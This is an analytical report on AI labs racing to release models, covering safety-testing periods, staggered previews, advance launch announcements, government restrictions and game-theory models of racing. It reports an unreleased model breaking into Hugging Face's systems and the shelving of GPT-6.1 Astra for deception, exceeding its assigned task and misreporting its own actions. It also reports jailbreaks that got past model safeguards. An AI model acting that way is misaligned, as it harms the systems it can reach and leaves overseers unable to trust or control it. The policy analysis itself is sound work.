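OpenAI and Anthropic also keep their better-known promises in a different document from the one they use to comply with the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under SB 53 and summarizes its approach under the EU Code. The competitor clause is in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's legal framework covers smaller disasters, such as one causing more than 50 deaths, and rules out releasing a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. Its risk-assessment rules require tests before release but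 don't specify how many days they should take. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for SB 53. A court might therefore find that breaking a promise in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't violate SB 53's requirement that a company follow its framework.

The annual audits in Illinois could make it harder for labs to shorten tests unnoticed. An auditor who can see test plans and results could compare the testing a lab planned with the testing it did, which outsiders have never been able to do. But the first audits won't begin until 2028, and they will review releases that have already happened.

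### Claude in 2022 and OpenAI's open-weight model in 2025

Labs have sometimes held models back even when no law required it. Anthropic held back the first version of Claude in 2022. Its reasons included safety research and, as it explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), not wanting to speed up progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic had no safety framework yet, and no failed test caused the delay.

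Anthropic was also under little pressure at the time. Google was keeping LaMDA from the public, and ChatGPT was still months away. Anthropic began offering Claude in March 2023, after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Rivals' launches had removed its main reason for waiting, because releasing Claude would no longer reveal much that was new. Anthropic might have waited longer if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT, but it would not necessarily have used the extra time for testing.

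OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, is a better example of a delay for testing. OpenAI had planned to release it in early summer 2025. In June Altman postponed it until later in the summer for a product-related reason, saying that the research team had done something unexpected that was worth the wait. On 11 July he postponed it again because OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas.

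Altman said OpenAI postponed the release because it couldn't take the model back once people had downloaded it. If testers find a fault in ChatGPT after a launch, OpenAI can add a filter or withdraw the model. Harm that testing misses in an open-weight model is much harder to undo, so an extra week of tests is worth more. Outside experts spent weeks reviewing OpenAI's misuse experiments, which is consistent with Altman's explanation. OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August, 25 days after the second postponement.

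Competition didn't prevent that delay. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released a strong open-weight model, Kimi K2, on the day Altman announced the delay. Some observers suspected that OpenAI wanted more time to improve its own model in response, and they may be right. OpenAI had little revenue to lose, since it was giving the model away. The case shows that a lab will add weeks of testing when it can't undo mistakes and loses little by waiting.

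### Astra and the two-week pause

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI slowed down a much more valuable product, Astra. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Then, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

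OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI used the time to strengthen the isolated computer environments in which models work and to try to break into them. It kept its largest planned training run on hold, and many Astra projects couldn't resume until they met stricter security rules. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, and wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

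A test result, a written rule and the break-in all contributed to this pause. OpenAI told reporters that the changes were part of a wider tightening of standards and not simply a reaction to Hugging Face, according to Axios. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also spoke of the urgency of preparing for similar development outside OpenAI, so the company paused even though it had its rivals in mind.

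The pause didn't give every outside evaluator more time. OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later, 27 days after its first warning. Apollo Research had only three days with the model, and UK AISI hadn't finished its experiments when the system card came out. OpenAI's rule required stronger safeguards for a Critical model, but no rule made the company wait for outside evaluators.

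### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back for instructions. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than the previous Astra in two evaluations, one on staying within what the user had authorised and the other on reporting its own actions accurately.

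OpenAI's decision is the clearest public case of a leading lab stopping a release because of test results. Google, by contrast, changed its reviewers' findings on Bard and went ahead. OpenAI publicly attributed its decision to a failure to meet its own standards. It didn't cite a law or the competitor clause, and no outside body is known to have ordered it to stop.

OpenAI's rival Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 that same month, and OpenAI was about to hold its developer conference. But waiting may have hurt OpenAI less than this timing suggests. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, points out that the company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before. Customers already had three new OpenAI models. A delay would have hurt the company much more if its best product had been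 six months old.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to fix the model. Gangwar writes that the model was expected to be especially good at working without human help. Such a model is much less useful to a business if it takes unauthorised actions and then misreports them. Another incident would also have done OpenAI more damage because of the earlier break-in at Hugging Face. A lab might be less willing to cancel a model whose faults threaten only outsiders, such as one that is reliable for paying customers but too helpful to someone making a weapon.

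Academics welcomed the decision but wanted someone other than OpenAI to make such decisions. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight and noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what the two failed criteria meant. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield argued for enforceable rules led by governments. Their objection is hard to answer, because a company that voluntarily cancels a release in September can still choose to go ahead with a similar one in March.

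In November, OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and said that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The cancelled October launch supports this, but slower releases don't necessarily mean longer tests. OpenAI may have spent the extra time retraining models, building isolated environments or adding monitoring, and its testers may have had the same number of days with the final version as before.

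## Would staggered releases reduce racing?

In a staggered release, a lab opens a new model to a small group first and to everyone later. The lab can test the model under limited use, and its rivals may have less reason to hurry because most of their customers can't switch yet. Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government tried versions of this in 2026. The delays gave the labs more time to work on safeguards, but there is little sign that rivals used the time to test longer.

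### How a preview could slow a race

In the earlier model, lab B loses $10 million for each week of delay and plans 6.0 weeks of testing. Suppose lab A presents a better AI model two weeks into those tests. If A releases it to everyone and this costs B an extra $10 million a week, B should stop testing after a total of 4.6 weeks. If A instead lets only a few customers use it for the first four weeks, B's cost of delay barely changes until week 6, when B has finished its tests. B therefore tests for 1.4 weeks longer than it would after a full release.

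A shorter preview may not extend B's testing. If it lasts one week, B's extra losses start in week 3 and B still stops testing after 4.6 weeks. If it lasts three weeks, B tests until week 5, only 0.4 weeks longer. The preview helps only if it covers the weeks of testing that B would otherwise drop, and A is unlikely to know which weeks those are.

The preview also helps A. A fault that A's tests missed will do less damage among 50 users than among millions, and A can fix it before the public launch. A can also show investors that it has the best model, so it gives up less by waiting. If the main danger is hacking, defenders can use the model to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers have anything similar. Defenders lose this head start when a rival releases an equally capable model without restrictions.

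### How a preview could speed one up

B's customers may react when A announces its model rather than when A releases it publicly. If they put off signing contracts with B because they expect to get A's model soon, B starts losing money on the first day of the preview. B then has as much reason to shorten its safety testing as if A had released the model to everyone.

A preview also leaves B a reason to race, because B could still be the first to offer such a model to the public. If B knows when the preview ends, that date becomes a deadline. In the earlier example of a fixed date, a bonus of just over $14 million was enough to make a lab drop two weeks of tests.

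A may hurry too. If a preview is enough to claim first place, A has a reason to start one before finishing its tests, and labs may begin racing to hold previews. OpenAI did something similar with Deep Research, which paying subscribers used while the company ran more tests.

Finally, the customers that A selects get a head start over their competitors. A bank whose rival has had the model for a month will press A for access or buy the best model immediately available from B.

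### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages because it feared people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. In February 2019 it released only a small version with 124 million parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. OpenAI intended the stages to give researchers time to study how people might misuse each version.

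Others caught up before OpenAI had finished releasing GPT-2 in stages. In August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own version of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. Nvidia announced a model more than five times as large that same month. The staged release therefore kept a model of GPT-2's full size from the public for about six months, not nine. But GPT-2 is a poor guide to racing today, because it had no paying customers for a rival to win.

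### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, through Project Glasswing. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, wrote that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare.

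Anthropic itself decided on the restriction. It published a 244-page system card, its first for a model it wasn't selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. It announced no plans for a commercial release, so rivals had no date to beat.

The partners used the time to look for flaws in their own software. By 2 June they had found more than 10,000 serious or critical ones, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the slow part was now checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them. The 10,000 discoveries therefore don't measure how much safer the software had become.

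Anthropic also worked on safeguards for a public version. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them by moving staff from other teams. The US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests.

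On 9 June, nine weeks after the preview began, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable's filters blocked many more harmless requests than earlier models' filters did, because Anthropic preferred annoying some users to missing an attack.

The timing is odd, though, because only a week before releasing Fable, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had developed the safeguards needed for a general release. The safeguards may have been almost finished by then, or Anthropic may have settled for weaker ones than it had wanted. OpenAI was already showing GPT-5.6 to the government, but there is no evidence that this influenced Anthropic's release date.

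### The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government interrupted this release after three days. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order that barred foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case Fable wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called this a narrow finding that didn't justify recalling the model. The company argued that applying the same standard to every lab would essentially stop all new releases.

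Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. If Anthropic is right, the order took one product off the market, but other models still had the ability that had caused the concern.

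The interruption did lead to more testing and a stronger safeguard. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, and US CAISI tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. The new filter also blocks more ordinary programming requests than the old safeguards did. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and staff to help the testers.

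On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public got Fable back the next day, after 19 days without it. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had been making sure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). That aim is much broader than repairing one fault, and another lab would find it hard to know in advance whether its model met it.

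### The GPT-5.6 preview

The government asked for limits on GPT-5.6 before the launch. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month before it opened a preview on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that around 20 companies, all approved by the government, had access at first. OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release, but hadn't expected officials to approve each customer.

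Accounts differ on who made the decision. Stan reports that Altman told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer". Executives said that OpenAI sent the government a list and got feedback on it, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. But a White House official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but doing so two weeks after the order against Anthropic would have been a serious risk.

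OpenAI accepted the preview as the fastest way to a wide release, but objected to making such a process permanent. It argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the process kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks. That is a fair criticism of a preview for 20 companies, but it applies less to Glasswing, which had about 200 partners by then. Anthropic had selected them largely because so many people depended on their software.

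Several groups tested the model before and during the preview. Four private organisations began red-teaming its safeguards on 3 June, 23 days before the preview, and continued for more than a month. OpenAI made fixes in response. If OpenAI would otherwise have released the model to everyone on 26 June, the preview gave it 13 more days to find and fix faults, on top of the 23 since red-teaming began. US CAISI also ran tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions.

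Altman told CNBC that the government's testers found problems and that OpenAI made "many changes" in response, though in some cases it argued that the model's behaviour was good. CNBC's *Transcript* doesn't list the changes, so it is unclear how many made the model safer.

The two system cards give some idea of what OpenAI did in the 13 days between them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) and the final *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) share many results, including the scores for prompt injection and health questions. Both report more than 700,000 hours of computing time on a standard chip for automated red-teaming. OpenAI therefore seems to have done most of its ordinary testing before the preview. The later card's introduction adds that OpenAI was taking "a more conservative approach" and that Sol, the most powerful version of GPT-5.6, blocked about ten times as much potentially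 harmful hacking activity as earlier models. That figure doesn't show how much stricter the safeguards became during the 13 days, because it doesn't compare them with the preview's.

Even after the extra time, it was unclear whether the safeguards were strong enough. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of its tests. OpenAI worked to block them, but UK AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones. OpenAI still released the model to the public on 9 July and said that testing would continue.

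### What rivals did after each preview

The table shows what other labs did after each restriction or announcement.

| Event | What a rival did next | Sign that it hurried, waited or copied |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April | Outside tests had begun before 7 April |
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to approved users in early May | Similar restriction, but OpenAI had a scheme before Mythos |
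| Mythos Preview, 7 April | Google offered Anthropic's model to selected cloud customers | Joined the preview |
| Fable 5 withdrawn, 12 June | OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June | Waited because the government asked |
| GPT-5.6 preview, 26 June | Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July | Followed the end of the export controls |
| GPT-5.6 launch date announced, 7 July | SpaceXAI announced Grok 4.5 overnight and released it that week | Timing only |
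| GPT-5.6 launch date announced, 7 July | Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July | Timing only |

GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after Mythos Preview, which makes it the most obvious candidate for a rushed response, but SecureBio was already testing GPT-5.5 before Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI may still have hurried at the end, since UK AISI couldn't check the final safeguards, but there is no public evidence that Mythos was the reason.

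OpenAI had little reason to fear losing customers, because Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview for securing software and an ordinary business that used ChatGPT couldn't switch to it. OpenAI may have worried more about looking second-best. Altman dismissed Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing", and within days OpenAI restricted a model of its own, according to Machine Herald (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

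That model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was the top of three access levels. The public got GPT-5.5 with standard restrictions, some defenders got looser filters, and a smaller group got the cyber version. OpenAI had started this kind of programme in February, two months before Mythos Preview, so it didn't simply copy Anthropic. It released the ordinary model before the restricted one, so the restriction didn't delay the public launch.

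Google Cloud offered Mythos Preview to selected customers, and Google was a Glasswing partner, so it could earn some of the revenue from its rival's model and use the model to secure its own software. This may have made Google less eager to respond, though its AI developers still had to catch up with a competitor.

As far as is known, no Chinese lab has said that it hurried or waited because of Mythos Preview, and neither have Google, Meta or SpaceXAI. Anthropic's tests included Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which was available by the end of June, but that doesn't show whether Moonshot had changed its schedule.

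Rivals kept developing models like Mythos. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months. Twenty-four days later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, while writing about a third as much text. By that one measure, Anthropic's lead lasted less than 12 weeks, so a lab can't count on a preview giving defenders a year to prepare.

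The reaction in July looks more like racing. OpenAI announced late on 7 July that GPT-5.6 would go public two days later. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, said overnight that Grok 4.5 would soon be available, according to Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026). But SpaceXAI must have been close to finishing the model already. If Musk was reacting to OpenAI, the launch date seems to have prompted him rather than the preview, which had already been running for 11 days.

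### One company's choice or a rule for everyone

A lab that restricts its own model can't stop its rivals from selling theirs. While Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The government's request over GPT-5.6 restricted only OpenAI, leaving Meta and SpaceXAI free to prepare their July launches.

A waiting period that applied to every lab would weaken the incentive to cut testing short. Suppose a rival has launched and each week of delay costs lab B $100 million. In the earlier model, B tests for 1.4 weeks and leaves $200 million of expected harm. If the government required every new AI model to wait 30 days before release, B would lose no further sales by testing and repairing during that time. It would test for the full 4.3 weeks, reducing the expected harm to about $47 million. Its rivals couldn't use the delay to get ahead, because their next models would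 have to wait too.

The US has moved some way towards such a rule. An executive order of 2 June told agencies to create a voluntary process in which labs could give the government up to 30 days of access before a release. The order also bars compulsory licensing. OpenAI's executives said on 26 June that the process didn't exist yet. By September the government had reviewed Astra, and Altman said that OpenAI "of course" took part, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). The White House doesn't plan to publish the rules, so a lab can't easily tell whether its competitors face the same delay.

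Outsiders will also find it hard to judge what the government does with its 30 days. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the White House moved CAISI's work into a classified process in June. Secrecy may be sensible for tests that reveal how to attack a power grid, but it means that a lab could spend the month on legal negotiations while the public might assume it was used for testing.

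A fixed delay could also make labs race to submit their models early. If the 30 days begin when a lab submits its model, the lab has a reason to submit an unfinished version and keep changing it. Officials might then spend most of the month examining a version that is never released. A rule could prevent this by restarting part of the delay after a major change, though labs and officials would argue about what counts as major.

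An American rule requiring staggered releases would not bind Chinese labs. Its effect on racing would depend on how many customers those labs could win during the delay. Companies that avoid Chinese models for security reasons would wait for the American ones, but customers looking for the cheapest model might not wait.

### When waiting relieves the pressure

A preview is most likely to relieve pressure on a rival when the rival's customers can't yet switch to the new model. Glasswing came close to this because its partners could use Mythos Preview only for a narrow purpose. By contrast, OpenAI had promised a wide release of GPT-5.6 within weeks, so a customer choosing a supplier could wait for it.

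The lab holding the preview also has to keep its customers. During Fable's 19 days offline, Anthropic could still sell Opus 4.8, but customers who wanted a better model had a reason to look elsewhere. One investor who had tested both Fable and GPT-5.6 preferred Fable for almost every task. OpenAI would therefore have faced less competition if it had launched while Fable was offline, but the government's request took that chance away. OpenAI launched eight days after Fable returned, and there is no public sign that it dropped tests to do so.

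How a lab uses the gap matters as much as its length. OpenAI repaired safeguards between the preview and the public launch, and Anthropic built new ones during Glasswing. But a lab can also use a restricted release as an excuse to test less, arguing that only trusted customers will have the model. Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to a small set of vetted organisations and declined to let UK AISI test it before release. The restriction may have made the refusal easier to defend, although Anthropic's reason for refusing isn't public.

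Some limited releases are no longer followed by wider access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* is still available only to vetted organisations, while the public uses Fable 5.2, the same model with stronger safeguards. This keeps the most dangerous abilities from most users, but it doesn't give rivals any extra time, because the public version can come out on the same day.

The 2026 previews mostly helped the labs that held them. Previews would do more to slow rivals if every lab had to wait. The voluntary American process might ensure this if all the leading developers took part. Otherwise, a lab that restricts its model has to hope its rivals will also use the time for testing.

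## Would announcing launches in advance reduce racing?

A lab can give its rivals time by announcing its launch date in advance, without letting anyone use the model early. At least the timing won't surprise them. But rivals will also know how fast they must move to launch first, and some may test less as a result.

### How many weeks' notice?

Suppose lab B needs three more weeks to finish a model and then plans six weeks of testing, so it expects to launch in nine weeks. If lab A announces a launch ten weeks away, B can test in full and still be first. If A's launch is seven weeks away, B can be first only by testing for less than four weeks. If A's launch is two weeks away, B can't finish its model in time to be first, so it faces only the pressure to catch up.

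Notice of between three and nine weeks therefore tempts B to cut its testing. The table uses the invented figures from the earlier cost-of-delay model, in which B's best testing time is six weeks. The last column shows how much being first must be worth before B gains by launching early.

| Notice from A | Testing B can do and still be first | Value of being first that would tempt B |
|---|---|---|
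| 10 weeks | All 6 weeks | No cut needed |
| 8 weeks | Under 5 weeks | More than $3 million |
| 7 weeks | Under 4 weeks | More than $14 million |
| 5 weeks | Under 2 weeks | More than $87 million |
| 4 weeks | Under 1 week | More than $173 million |
| 2 weeks | B can't be first | No value is enough |

If being first is worth $100 million, B drops about one week of testing when it has eight weeks' notice and about four weeks of testing when it has five weeks' notice. With four weeks' notice, B would have to skip almost all its testing to launch first. That would cost more than $100 million, so B doesn't try. In this example, B cuts the most testing when A gives just under five weeks' notice.

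A surprise launch can shorten a rival's testing less than one announced in advance. Suppose A launches in week 5 without warning, and this costs B an extra $10 million a week. B has tested for two weeks by then and should continue until it has tested for 4.6 weeks in total. With five weeks' notice of the same launch, B would have tested for less than two weeks in total.

Advance notice helps most when B already feared that A would launch first. In the earlier example, B planned only 4.6 weeks of testing when it saw a 10% chance of a rival launch each week. If A then announces a launch date ten weeks away, B can test for the full six weeks.

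These results assume that B believes the date, that A keeps to it and that B can't finish its model sooner. They also assume that being first by a day is worth as much as being first by a month. The table leaves out the sales B would lose after A's launch, which would give B more reason to launch early. If A can bring its own date forward in response, both labs may keep moving their launches to earlier weeks, as in Fudenberg and Tirole's model of pre-emption.

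### Knowing how close a rival is

An announcement may also reveal how capable A's model is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed that such knowledge can make a race more dangerous.

In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of success, so a winner with a safety level of 0.3 has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

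For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, there is no risk if neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, because both choose complete safety. The formulas give a 33% chance of disaster if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both capabilities are public.

Close races produce that last increase. Suppose team A's capability is 1.8 and team B's is 1.7. If A knows only its own capability, it expects to be ahead of most possible rivals and chooses a safety level of 0.9. If both capabilities are public, B can see that it would win by choosing 0.79. To prevent this, A cuts its safety level to 0.1, where B could overtake it only by cutting its own to 0. The chance of disaster rises from 10% to 90%. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

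The same information helps when the teams' capabilities are far apart. If B's capability were 0.5, A would see that it was 1.3 ahead and could choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues found that public information can also be safer than private information when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking. At e = 0.5 and μ = 0.4, for example, the chance of disaster is 73% with public information and 82% with private.

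Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, kept most of this set-up but added luck. In their version, having the higher score only improves a team's odds of winning, and the size of the improvement depends on a number m, which they call decisiveness. A team that scores 0.1 higher than its rival wins about 52% of the time at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 99% at m = 50.

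In their calculations, public information is riskier than private information only when m is above about 6. When m is lower, a team in a close race gains little by cutting safety, while teams that learn they are far apart still compete less. *Racing to the Precipice* models the extreme case in which m is infinite.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples of both effects. The US knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme but underestimated it. When Sputnik went up in October 1957, the US learned that it was in a close race and gave its delayed programme priority. A US launch failed in December, and another succeeded in January. With missiles, ignorance made the US hurry. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range missiles, but by 1961 the US had 40 and the Soviets had 4. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because other political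 pressures also affected both programmes.

OpenAI may have made a similar mistake in 2022, when it reportedly rushed to release ChatGPT before Anthropic's chatbot, which Anthropic was not about to launch. If Anthropic had publicly said it would release nothing before the spring, OpenAI would have had less reason to set a two-week deadline.

Being first probably matters less in ordinary AI launches than in the races in these models. A lab that launches a week late can still win customers with a better or cheaper product, so it gains less by cutting safety. Being first matters more in the competition for attention, because the second lab to announce something may get little coverage. That may be why OpenAI reportedly wanted to launch GPT-4o the day before Google's conference rather than the day after.

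In both models, teams also choose their safety level only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and its risk grows as capability gets further ahead of safety research. Each firm may hold back because it expects that the other would otherwise start racing.

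Secrecy makes it harder for firms to refrain from racing. If a firm's new models stay hidden until it deploys them, it can build up a lead before its rival can respond. Fudenberg and Koh found that at intermediate levels of risk, firms can sustain restraint only if the delay between building a model and deploying it is short enough. At low risk they race no matter how short the delay is, and at high risk they can sustain restraint even with a long delay.

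More openness doesn't always reduce racing. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can stop but not restart. They found that when firms only partly trust each other, faster news of a rival's decision to stop can at first make stopping less likely, because each firm would rather wait for the other to stop. Once the news travels fast enough, stopping becomes possible again.

Announcing a launch date doesn't give rivals the information that would help them hold back, because a lab can announce a modest model for March while privately training a much stronger one. Mutual restraint would require labs to disclose what they have built internally, but *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that such disclosure could be dangerous in a close race.

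### Customers who wait

Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner's 1986 article *Installed Base and Compatibility* explains why a company might announce a product early. In their model, people benefit from using the same technology as others, and new users arrive over time. If new users know that a better technology is coming, some will wait for it instead of adopting the old one. This slows the old technology's growth, and the announcement alone can decide which technology wins. People can end up worse off overall, because the old technology's existing users lose the benefits of a growing group.

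Lab A's announcement, like a preview, can therefore reduce lab B's sales before A launches. The effect is probably weaker for chatbots than in Farrell and Saloner's model, because a chatbot doesn't become much more useful to one person when others use it too. It may be stronger for businesses that build their software around one lab's tools and would find it expensive to switch.

B can also protect its testing time by announcing its own model early. Suppose A's surprise launch raises B's cost of delay from $10 million to $20 million a week and cuts B's best testing time to 4.6 weeks. If B's announcement persuades half of the customers it would have lost to wait for its model, the cost falls to $15 million a week and the best testing time rises to 5.2 weeks. But if B also promises a release date, it gives its testers a new deadline.

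Customers will wait only if they believe the announcement. In *Truth or Consequences* (2001), Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao studied software that companies released later than announced, often called vaporware. They concluded that some companies deliberately announced dates they would miss in order to discourage competitors. An AI lab could do the same by announcing a model well before it was ready. Its rivals might give up, or they might shorten their safety tests to beat a launch that wasn't going to happen on time.

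An announced launch date can do harm even when it is false. Labs that repeatedly miss their dates will lose credibility, but they can easily excuse a delay by saying that safety tests took longer than expected. A rule that punished missed dates would discourage false announcements, but it would also push honest labs to release on time even when their tests had found a problem.

### Four months' notice of o3

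OpenAI showed its o3 model on 20 December 2024 and released it as a standalone product on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. It published some of the model's test scores and invited outside safety researchers to apply for early access. At first it said only that o3 would follow shortly after o3-mini.

The four months' notice mainly helped testers by letting them apply and prepare. Researchers who had never worked with OpenAI could propose tests, and those with access to o3-mini could practise on a smaller model from the same family. But METR had access to o3 itself for only two to three weeks, and some testers reportedly had less than a week.

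The model also changed between its announcement and release. ARC Prize, a non-profit that tested o3 on visual puzzles for the December announcement, reported in April that the released version was a different model. Evaluators could still have used tests from December to learn where to look for problems, but they would have had to repeat those tests on the final version.

Rivals learned in December roughly how capable o3 was, so its capability shouldn't have surprised them in April. They learned much less about when it would come out. In February Altman said that OpenAI would no longer release o3 separately, and on 4 April he said that it would, probably within a couple of weeks. OpenAI released it 12 days later. A rival that was still finishing a model on 4 April would have had little chance of launching before o3.

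Nobody has shown that the December announcement made a rival cut its tests. DeepSeek and other rivals were already building reasoning models. Meta released Llama 4 the day after Altman's message in April, which left little time to change its testing. The December announcement may have relieved pressure on OpenAI, since the company could show investors and customers what it had built without releasing the model. But OpenAI didn't hold o3 back the whole time, because it put an early version into Deep Research in February.

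### Telling only a government or an evaluator

A lab can also give notice in confidence. If A tells a government institute that it will launch in ten weeks, the institute can book experts and write new tests without B learning the date and trying to beat it. The launch would still surprise B. Confidential notice would mainly improve the testing of A's model, whereas public notice also affects the testing of B's.

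*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a similar choice, in which a lab finds evidence that its model is dangerous and must decide whether to warn others. A public warning helps people protect themselves, but it also suggests that the lab is ahead, so a rival may speed up its research. Advanced labs lose the most from this, so they keep quiet more often.

In Ding's worked example, which uses invented numbers, the rival speeds up after 61% of public warnings. Adding a confidential channel, which reaches fewer defenders but stays hidden from the rival, lowers that to 8% and raises the share of advanced labs that report a danger they have found from 18% to 31%. If the rival responded to public warnings more often than that, advanced labs would all report privately, and a public warning would no longer be a sign that the lab was worth chasing.

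Those figures concern warnings about danger, not launch dates, and depend on the confidential channel never leaking. Ding notes that OpenAI reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. A leaked launch date could prompt a similar response. An evaluator may also reveal A's launch date unintentionally by telling B that all its biology experts are busy in March.

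### A minimum testing time

An agreed minimum testing time would directly limit how much B could cut. If every lab had to test for at least 20 business days, the figure in the EU Code, B could cut its testing from six weeks to four but no further. In the notice example, B would no longer be tempted to beat a launch five or seven weeks away, because it couldn't legally be first.

Like a compulsory waiting period, a minimum testing period means B loses less by delaying, because it couldn't launch during those weeks anyway. B doesn't need to know A's launch date because it knows A must test for the same minimum. A surprise launch could still lead B to cut part of the remaining two weeks of testing it had planned.

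A minimum testing period would have to start when an outside evaluator receives the final model, or labs could start the count by submitting an unfinished version. The minimum wouldn't ensure good tests, because a lab could meet a four-week requirement by running a few automated tests in the first week and leaving the model unexamined for the other three.

### Agreed limits on capability

The leading labs have recently discussed limits on the models themselves. Fudenberg and Koh write in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing AI progress so safety research could catch up. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI soon voiced support.

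In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Pachocki (2026) proposed a way to measure that progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's prediction of the next piece of text is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, while acknowledging that they gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress.

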